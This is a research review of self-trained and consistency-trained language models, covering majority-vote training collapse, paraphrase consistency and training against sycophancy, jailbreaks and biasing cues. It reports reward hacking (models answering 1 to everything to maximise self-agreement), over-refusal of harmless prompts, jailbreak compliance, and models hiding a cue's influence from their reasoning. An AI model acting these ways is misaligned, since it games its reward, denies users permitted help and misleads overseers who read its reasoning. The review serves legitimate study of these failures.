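Wang and colleagues recorded a severe failure when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority-vote answers to AIME 2025. Before training, 0.8% of its single samples were correct. Agreement among its samples rose to nearly 100% during training, while the accuracy of the voted answers stayed near zero. By the end, none of the samples were correct. Someone without the correct answers would have seen only the rising agreement, which looks like progress.

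### Collapse over longer training

A model can also learn to give the same answer repeatedly without answering the question. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers to several sets of mathematics problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 samples per problem. At first, accuracy on separate competition benchmarks rose about as fast as in training with correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy. On DAPO, a difficult set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, before the first pass through the problems was complete. It then fell sharply, while training with correct answers continued to improve the model.

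By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of 1. The reward had jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches its own vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a similar example from science problems. After 846 steps, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its samples did the same and earned the full reward.

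In the proof by He and colleagues, the model settles on its first majority answer to each question. The proof doesn't predict this kind of collapse, because a model that answers 1 to everything has abandoned most of those answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when training keeps supplying hard problems, a fixed answer is easier to learn than a way to solve them.

Adjusting the training settings delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. He et al. varied four settings for five kinds of reward that a model can calculate from its own outputs, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. With the most stable settings, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the DAPO dataset. The timing also depended on the starting model. Under the default settings, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step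 200. A 1.5B Qwen model that had already been trained further on reasoning didn't collapse during the experiment.

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to test which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training with correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The test requires an answer key, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the correct ones, although they say it needs no correct answers.

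In their experiments, training for 600 steps stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to collapse on 512 or more. This is probably because, with few problems, the samples for each one soon agree, so the advantages become zero and the model stops changing. That would explain why TTRL often works on small benchmarks. But a small set doesn't protect a model that gets almost every problem wrong. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues still saw two of their five models collapse on it with every method they tried.

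### Contaminated benchmarks and spurious rewards

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the votes taught the model to reason. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes as unsettled when label-free training works, and lists two other sources of gains identified by earlier studies. One is contamination. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the pre-training data, training may only make the model better at recalling them. The other is spurious rewards, which have little or no connection to correctness but still raise the score, perhaps by encouraging habits the model already had.

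The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so they can't have memorised the answers to AIME 2025. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on it from 6.1% to 17.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's from 8.0% to 15.2%. These gains amount to only two or three problems out of 30, and other models gained little or collapsed. But they show that contamination can't explain all of TTRL's success.

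Training on majority votes can improve a model even when the votes are wrong. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training, none of the majority answers were right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. The model could not have learned correct answers from these votes, so it must have gained something more general, such as better formatting or a more consistent style of reasoning. Zuo and colleagues compared TTRL with the untrained model and with training on correct answers. A further run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the vote.

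### Stopping early and filtering by agreement

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other benchmarks peaked at nearly the same step. This method does require labels, but only a small number.

Keeping the original model's votes as permanent labels also made training much more stable. Because the labels don't change with the model, it can't earn a reward by changing its answer to 1 on every question. However, fixed labels also mean that any wrong ones are never corrected.

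A third approach is to train only on questions with strong agreement. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO questions on which the original model's votes were most concentrated. Three passes over this subset caused no collapse, and accuracy was about as high as after training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The same subset also worked for Qwen3-14B-Base. Sampled answers to these easier questions soon agreed about 90% of the time, so the model had little to gain by exploiting the reward. Longer training could still cause collapse, and filtering doesn't remove questions on which the model mostly gives the same wrong answer.

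### Weighted votes and reworded questions

Other methods are designed to improve the pseudo-labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCOPE, which weights each vote by the model's average token confidence over the steps of its reasoning. SCOPE also splits the samples into subgroups and labels each subgroup by a weighted vote over answers redrawn at random from the full set. When the vote is close, different subgroups can get different labels, so training doesn't commit the model to one answer as quickly.

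TTVS, by Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, has the model rewrite each question as it trains. It does this only for questions where between 12.5% and 87.5% of the samples agree with the vote. The model then trains on each wording separately and on a vote pooled across wordings. The two studies ran TTRL on Qwen3-8B with nearly identical results, so their gains are roughly comparable:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
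|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, in the SCOPE study | 47.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% |
| SCOPE | 52.7% | 74.1% | 91.0% |
| TTRL, in the TTVS study | 46.7% | 68.6% | 89.2% |
| TTVS | 50.0% | 72.3% | 92.6% |

The improvements on AIME amount to one or two problems. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, SCOPE scored 61.7%, slightly below TTRL's 62.9%. The TTVS rewriting prompt includes the voted answer and asks for new questions with the same answer. If the vote is wrong, the model might alter the problem to fit the wrong answer.

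Rewording the questions may also delay collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that plain majority votes became much less accurate during training on MATH, while votes stayed accurate with a method that also used rephrased questions. However, in Wang and colleagues' comparison, that method and TTRL each collapsed in three of 30 settings.

### Smaller updates where the vote is split

Wang and colleagues' own method, PC-Dr.DPO, addresses sampling error by making more cautious updates when a vote is close. It draws 32 samples per question and forms eight pairs, each with one chain that reached the chosen answer and one that didn't. The model's current preference for the first chain in pair i is νᵢ, the quantity inside the logarithm in the DPO loss. The pair's weight is

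wᵢ = νᵢ^(1/b) / Σⱼ νⱼ^(1/b), with b = 2 × agreement

Lower agreement gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the chosen order. Those pairs have small gradients, because a pair's gradient is proportional to 1 − νᵢ. For two pairs with ν of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights at 100% agreement are 0.57 and 0.43, and the weighted average of 1 − ν is 0.27. At 25% agreement the weights are 0.76 and 0.24, and the average falls to 0.19, so the update is likely to be about 30% smaller.

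The effect may often be weaker than this. Each round uses the current model as the reference, so every ν starts at 0.5 and all the weights start equal. The weights diverge only as the model moves away from the reference within that round.

For each answer, the method adds up how much the previous update raised the log-probability of the chains that led to it, then picks the answer with the highest total rather than the most votes. It also stores the chains for any question on which all samples agree. If a later vote contradicts the stored answer, the model trains on the stored chains again.

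Tests with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct suggest that the first two parts each help. The full method scored 45.8% on AMC and 73.3% on MATH-500. Using the same b for every question lowered these scores to 42.0% and 72.3%, and using an ordinary vote count lowered them to 44.6% and 71.4%. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, removing the stored chains reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

Across five models and six benchmarks, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings. Those 24 include 18 wins, five of them by less than one percentage point, four ties, and two settings where every method collapsed. Its clearest advantage was on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% and PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. Wang and colleagues scored each model at the end of a fixed training period, which penalises methods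 that peak early. This is a fair test for users who have no labelled questions with which to decide when to stop training.

The method does nothing about systematic error. High agreement makes the weights more equal and permits larger updates, even when the answer is wrong.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

Some methods replace the vote with a check of the answer. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. They rewarded two Qwen3 base models according to the models' own checks. Around step 200, the models began to exploit errors in the checking and the rewards became less accurate, but the accuracy then recovered and the models kept improving. The approach depends on how well a model can check its work. The smaller base model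 succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

Checking also helps when a question has several right answers. Majority voting rewards only the most common answer, so training suppresses the others even if they are valid. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, studied such tasks, including one in which many three-dimensional structures can fit the evidence. Their method has the model check each distinct answer several times and gives larger rewards to rare answers that pass. Qwen3-8B found an average of 9.1% of the valid structures per problem after TTRL and 57.1% after training with this method. On a set of mathematics problems with several solutions, Qwen3-1.7B found 34.4% of the solutions after TTRL and 44.3% after training with this method, which was still lower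 than its score before any training.

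## Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

Training on majority votes usually makes a model agree with itself on one wording of a question, but a user who phrases the question differently may still get another answer. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably fix this. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of reasoning problems. They measured the chance that a model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. If θ is a model's accuracy over the paraphrases of one problem, this chance is

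P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²]

A model that answers 80% of the paraphrases of every problem correctly scores 0.68, while one that gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest scores 1. Pre-training raised the score sharply, but fine-tuning did not.

Researchers have therefore designed training methods aimed at wording itself. The idea behind most of them is older than today's language models.

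### Consistency regularisation

Consistency regularisation is widely used in semi-supervised learning, where a few training examples have labels and many do not. If x′ is an altered copy of x, the model minimises

loss = −log p(y | x) on labelled examples + λ D(p(· | x), p(· | x′)) on unlabelled ones

Here D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Unsupervised Data Augmentation (Xie et al., 2020) applied this penalty to text by translating a passage into another language and back. The passage doesn't need a label, as long as the translation is unlikely to change what the right label would be. The model learns the task from labelled examples, and the penalty extends what it has learned to similar inputs.

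### Many wordings with the same answer

The simplest method for prompts is to vary their wording during fine-tuning, without adding a penalty. Fine-tuning often puts every example into one fixed template, and the model can come to depend on it. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which changing one word of the prompt lowered accuracy from 86% to 67%. Its method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, has ten language models write prompts for a task, then switches to another random prompt every few training steps while keeping the right answers the same.

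Wei and colleagues kept about one prompt in nine for testing. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five test sets.

| Fine-tuning | Mean accuracy on unseen prompts | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One prompt chosen by an automatic search | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| PAFT | 87.6% | 1.6 points |

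The same language models wrote the training and test prompts, so real users' prompts might differ more from the training prompts than these did.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran a better-controlled test on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its developers had fine-tuned it on a single instruction for each of ten simulated tasks. It succeeded 85.6% of the time with those instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase. A prompt ensemble of three paraphrases reached only 53.2%, because the model did badly on all of them.

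Li and colleagues then trained two copies further on the same demonstrations, one with the original instructions and one with 210 paraphrases.

| Further training | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Paraphrases withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The copy trained on the original instructions performed only slightly better on paraphrases after training, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Adding a penalty for inconsistent outputs didn't measurably improve the results further.

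A robot could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring its instructions. To test for this, Li and colleagues gave the model the instruction for a different task and checked whether it completed the original one anyway. After training, it did so 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% before, so it was still using the instruction. Language models wrote all the paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that about a third of those evaluated changed the task. Leaving these out made little difference to the measured drop in performance from paraphrasing.

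### Penalising different outputs or internal activity

Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), which Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on a clean prompt and an altered version of it. Both have the same right answer, and a third term penalises differences between the model's outputs:

loss = λ₁ CE(clean) + λ₂ CE(altered) + λ₃ JS(p, q)

CE is the cross-entropy, or −log of the probability given to the right answer. The distributions p and q are the model's token probabilities for the two prompts, averaged over the positions in the answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

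JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(i) log[p(i)/m(i)]. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, JS is 0.06, so the model pays a small penalty even though its preferred answer is the same. If the second wording gives "yes" 0.1, JS rises to 0.37.

Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN), introduced by Yan and colleagues in 2024, compares the model's internal activity instead. It represents each prompt and answer by a vector h. The same example in another wording gives h⁺, and different examples give vectors h⁻. Sadrieh gives the added loss as

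−log [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ))]

where sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as h becomes more similar to h⁺ than to the others. One of the different examples uses the same template as h, which discourages the model from grouping inputs by their wording.

### The trivial solution

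The trivial solution of answering "yes" to everything occurs in practice. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, saw it in MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the original model favoured "yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" and "no" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing. When they trained the model only to give paraphrases the same yes-or-no probabilities, it was answering "Yes" to every question within one pass through the training data, and its accuracy had dropped to chance.

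They then added a cross-entropy term for the right answer, with the same weight as the consistency term. This penalizes a model that gives the same answer to every question. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 99% has a cross-entropy of 0.01 when the right answer is "yes", but 4.6 when it is "no".

With 500 training pairs, the combined loss reduced the share of questions on which a paraphrase changed the answer from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three questions out of 158. On a separate collection of X-rays, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't report a run with the accuracy term alone, so the contribution of the consistency term is unknown.

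### Swarm distillation

Labels prevent the trivial solution, but they aren't always available. In swarm distillation, which Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, introduced, the model learns entirely from its own answers. The method picks two prompts for the same input x, draws an answer ŷ from the model's probabilities under prompt i, and trains the model to give that answer under prompt j:

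loss = −E log p(ŷ | x, prompt j), with ŷ drawn from p(· | x, prompt i)

Zhou and colleagues took two precautions against collapse. They trained only a small adapter, and they kept the version of the model from just before a measure called Fleiss' kappa began its final decline:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of prompt pairs that produce the same answer. P_e is the share expected if each prompt produced answers at random with the same overall frequencies. If two answers are equally common, P_e is 0.5, and if 80% of pairs match, κ is 0.6. If the model starts answering "yes" 95% of the time, P_e rises to 0.905, and 91% agreement gives a κ of only about 0.05.

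Swarm distillation raised the accuracy of T0, a 3-billion-parameter model, on nine of 11 datasets. The largest gain was on RTE, from 64.6% to 75.2%. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in *Flip-Flop Consistency* and found that it helped much less. Average agreement between prompts fell by 0.4 percentage points, and the mean F1 score rose by 1.4. They point out that the method pulls every prompt's output towards the average, which gives bad prompts as much influence as good ones.

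### Flip-Flop Consistency

Their own method, Flip-Flop Consistency, also trains without labels but is more selective about which outputs to copy. For each question, it takes these steps:

1. Calculate the model's probability for every answer option under every wording, and record its preferred answer under each.
2. Look for an answer preferred under more than half the wordings. If there isn't one, skip the question.
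3. Train the model to give the majority answer under all the wordings.
4. Among the wordings that already produce this answer, find the few where the model prefers it most strongly. These form the confident group.
5. Pull the outputs for the remaining wordings towards the confident group's average, and pull the outputs within the group towards each other.

Suppose the model answers "true" under seven of ten wordings and "false" under the other three. Step 3 trains it to answer "true" under all ten. If the confident group contains four wordings, step 5 adjusts the outputs for the other six, including three that already produced "true". The adjustment is stronger when the difference in confidence is larger. A five–five split produces no training signal. If all ten wordings confidently produce the same answer, step 5 only brings their probabilities closer together.

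Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings each. Agreement, measured as the chance that two wordings produce the same answer, rose by an average of 11.62 percentage points, from 66.9% to 78.5%. Mean F1 rose by 8.94 points, from 47.5 to 56.5. Most of these gains came from the majority labels: without steps 4 and 5, agreement still rose by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36. The full method produced similar gains with Llama 3.2 3B.

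The averages conceal large differences between datasets, as these results for the Qwen model show:

| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9% | 77.0% |
| StoryCloze (ending a story) | 85.4 | 96.3 | 85.2% | 97.3% |
| ANLI R1 (entailment) | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| ANLI R3 (harder entailment) | 31.0 | 35.8 | 52.8% | 68.7% |
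| WiC (meaning of a word in two sentences) | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0% | 87.0% |

On ANLI R3, agreement rose by 16 points but F1 rose only five. On WiC, where the original model's majority answers were least reliable, agreement rose but F1 fell. The method also needed some labels in practice, because Hejabi and colleagues used F1 on labelled validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep.

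The gains often carried over to other tasks. Hejabi and colleagues trained on each of eight datasets and tested on the other ten, which gave 80 combinations. F1 rose in 74 of them and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.6 and 7.5 points. Training on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, raised F1 on the other datasets by an average of 11.8 points. This was more than the average gain from training on the test task itself, which suggests that much of the improvement may come from handling this type of prompt better in general. The method also improved results on wordings withheld from training, and training on more wordings usually increased the improvement.

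### Do the penalties add anything?

Sadrieh's master's thesis compared consistency penalties with ordinary training on the same paraphrases. It used four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on up to 48 datasets, then tested on 11 others whose tasks and wordings did not appear in training.

Among the schedules that simply train on the right answers, shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. A schedule like PAFT's, with one wording at a time, came first only for the smallest Llama model. PPCL was the best method overall for Llama 3.1 8B, but it did worse than training on a single wording for both Qwen models. CoIN's results varied less, but one of the plain schedules always matched or beat it.

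The penalties partly worked as designed. On the Llama models, PPCL made the output probabilities more alike for familiar tasks and wordings, but not for new ones. CoIN aligned the internal vectors at the end of the right answer, a point the model hasn't reached when a user asks a question. Sadrieh therefore moved the comparison to the end of the prompt. This aligned the vectors there but didn't make the models more robust, and the smallest model's score fell by 4.4 points.

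One difficulty is the interaction between wording and example, which accounts for Sadrieh's figure of 54%. The figure comes from comparing two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst wordings for a single example, averaged over examples. The global gap is the difference between the wordings with the highest and lowest average scores. The share of the local gap due to the interaction between wording and example is then

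1 − global gap / local gap

If one wording works only on example 1 and another only on example 2, the local gap is 1 and the global gap is 0, so the share is 100%. On HellaSwag the share was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

Different wordings also push the model's weights in different directions during training. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two of the five wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the changes shrank them by about a fifth. The wordings still agreed more than chance would predict, since five random directions would conflict on 94% of the weights.

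For each weight, Sadrieh's remedy finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1, the weight moves by 2.5 instead of the plain average of 1.33. For the two small models, this roughly halved the variation in scores when the same example was reworded, with little loss of accuracy. It had no such advantage for the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with adapters.

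The conflict was greatest in the network's early layers. Sadanandan and Behzadan also found that adapters in MedGemma's early layers reduced differences between paraphrases by 86%, compared with 80% for the middle layers and 63% for the late ones. Both results suggest that intervening works best close to where the model first processes the wording.

Sadrieh's results conflict less with the positive studies than they appear to. Hejabi and colleagues mainly compared their method with an untrained model, which is easier to beat than one trained on the same paraphrases. In direct comparisons, the extra terms added only 0.6 F1 points over majority labels alone for Hejabi and colleagues, and nothing measurable for Li and colleagues. Scoring also matters, because Hejabi and colleagues compared the probabilities of listed options, while Sadrieh mostly scored the text the models wrote, which is more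 sensitive to wording. However, Sadrieh tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty on only one model, so more tuning might have improved its results on the others.

### Effects on accuracy

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, built a benchmark from multiple-choice questions in three wordings: the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini and Claude. Its consistency score is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings)

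so an increase of one point means that the average deviation has halved. Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate each question, write their own paraphrase of it and check that the answer stayed the same. The table converts the scores back into standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: deviation | Maths: accuracy | Maths: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
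| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Fine-tuning usually improved both accuracy and consistency, but Llama became more consistent at mathematics while losing five points of accuracy, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Llama's deviations started high partly because Choi limited the benchmark to questions on which Llama 3.1 8B itself did well with only one or two of the three wordings.

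*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer wrongly. Even GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to at least one of five such paraphrases on 26% of the SimpleQuestions items that it answered correctly in their original wording. A language model judged whether the meanings matched, so some of these errors may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning.

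Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases and tested it on up to eight new paraphrases of each question. These are the results when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Right on every paraphrase | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

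The strict score in the third column more than tripled on SimpleQuestions. Some of that gain may come from practice on this type of question, because the baseline is the original model, not one fine-tuned on the original wordings. The score in the last column fell on both benchmarks. On some questions, the original model answered at least one paraphrase correctly but the fine-tuned model got them all wrong, so voting across those paraphrases could no longer produce the right answer.

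## Training a model to ignore misleading cues

When a misleading cue, such as a user's guess, sways a model's answer, the model's reasoning usually supports the suggested option without mentioning the cue. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a prompt with a cue (the wrapped prompt) as it did to the same prompt without one (the clean prompt). This doesn't require labeled correct answers, but it carries over both good and bad behavior from the clean prompt.

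### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT):

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a biasing cue to make the wrapped prompt. The cue points to a random option, which is sometimes the right one, so the model can't succeed by always rejecting the suggestion.
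3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the wrapped prompt.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Swarm distillation works in nearly the same way on paraphrases, except that any wording can supply the answer for any other, whereas in BCT the clean prompt always supplies it.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 of these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. The pairs used only one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer. They tested the model on new questions with that cue and eight others. For most cues, the biased reasoning rate is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. If a model picks the wrong answer B 12% of the time without the cue and 35% with it, the rate is 23 percentage points. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order cues, the rate is how often the answer changed.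 A control model had the same amount of extra training, but on clean prompts paired with its own clean responses.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square that marked the right option in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
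| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |

BCT reduced biased reasoning by 86% on the trained cue and by an average of 37% on the other eight. The control reduced it by 28% and 12%, so a small part of the benefit came from extra training on the model's own responses. Varying the wording of the training cue also helped. The training data contained 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and with a single phrasing the average reduction on the other cues was only 20%.

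The method helped least with the last two cues in the table, an argument for a wrong answer and the order of two responses. The argument gives the model flawed steps to copy. The order adds no text that the model could learn to ignore, and the prompt has no clean version because the responses must appear in some order.

Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests the model had started to ignore some text it was supposed to use.

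Learning to ignore suggestions didn't make the model more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 1 bit for an even split between two options. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after. The control also scored 1.10, so the slight increase probably came from the extra fine-tuning rather than the cues.

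### Matching internal activity

A model could also learn to process the wrapped prompt as if the cue weren't there. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT) for this purpose. It works on the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. The loss is

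E‖h_θ(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h_θ is the residual stream of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The average runs over all the layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question, the loss covers the question and not the remark. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match the activity at every token, but this made training unstable.

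Before training, the researchers tested the idea by copying the clean activity into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it read the wrapped prompt. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying the activity at one layer raised it to only 65%. The model trained with ACT reached 64%, less than half of the gain that copying had shown was possible.

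Restricting training to the second half of the layers worked less well, at 60%. This is consistent with *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, in which Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) later found that a user's opinion enters the residual stream early, through a few components. Training on suggestions also reduced the effect of asking "Are you sure?" on GPT-3.5, which is more notable because that question acts through different components.

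### Sycophancy and harmful requests

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
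| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

The researchers conclude that the methods reduce sycophancy equally well, which is fair for the Gemma models but less so for Gemini. Gemini followed few of the suggestions even before training, and ACT's gain was within the margin of error, while accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

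The methods differed much more on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's refusals. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused without the wrapping but answered with it. On one test, BCT reduced how often Gemini complied with harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%, and ACT reduced it to 52.2%.

BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on the first set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on the second. After ACT, the shares were 81.4% and 95.2%. These sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, and overstate the effect on ordinary users, who rarely write such prompts. The researchers left out the examples that developers normally add to training to prevent unnecessary refusals. Some of their other BCT settings gave smaller safety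 gains with fewer refusals.

The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the internal activity for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the outputs became more alike. Using both methods on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone, on both harmful and harmless requests.

Developers could instead fine-tune on good responses from an older model, but these can be worse than what the new model would write. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's responses to the sycophancy prompts, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. For harmful requests, they used responses from the much newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trained model complied with 11.2% of harmful requests, more than after BCT, but it also answered more of the harmless prompts.

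*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to four more problems. One is a model's tendency to take on a harmful persona from biographical facts in the prompt. The training for this problem uses 200 pairs about a single figure, and the tests cover 44 figures.

### Matching rates instead of responses

A clean response never mentions the cue, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. Training a model to copy clean responses therefore discourages it from mentioning the cue as well as from following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that the model can stop mentioning the cue while still following it in some answers. Someone checking its reasoning for such influences would then miss them.

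They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to ignore arguments for wrong answers, then tested them with that cue and five others. On questions where adding the cue switched the model's answer to the suggested one, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. A control trained only on clean prompts mentioned it about as often as the original model did. Chua and colleagues' study could hardly have detected such a drop, because GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of its biased answers even before training.

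Their alternative, rate matching, only compares how often a behaviour occurs. The model answers each clean prompt and each wrapped prompt 128 times. Let p be the share of wrapped answers that follow the cue, and p_ref the share of clean answers that pick the same option. Each wrapped answer gets the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p_ref is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. They depend only on the final answer, so the model is free to mention the cue in its reasoning.

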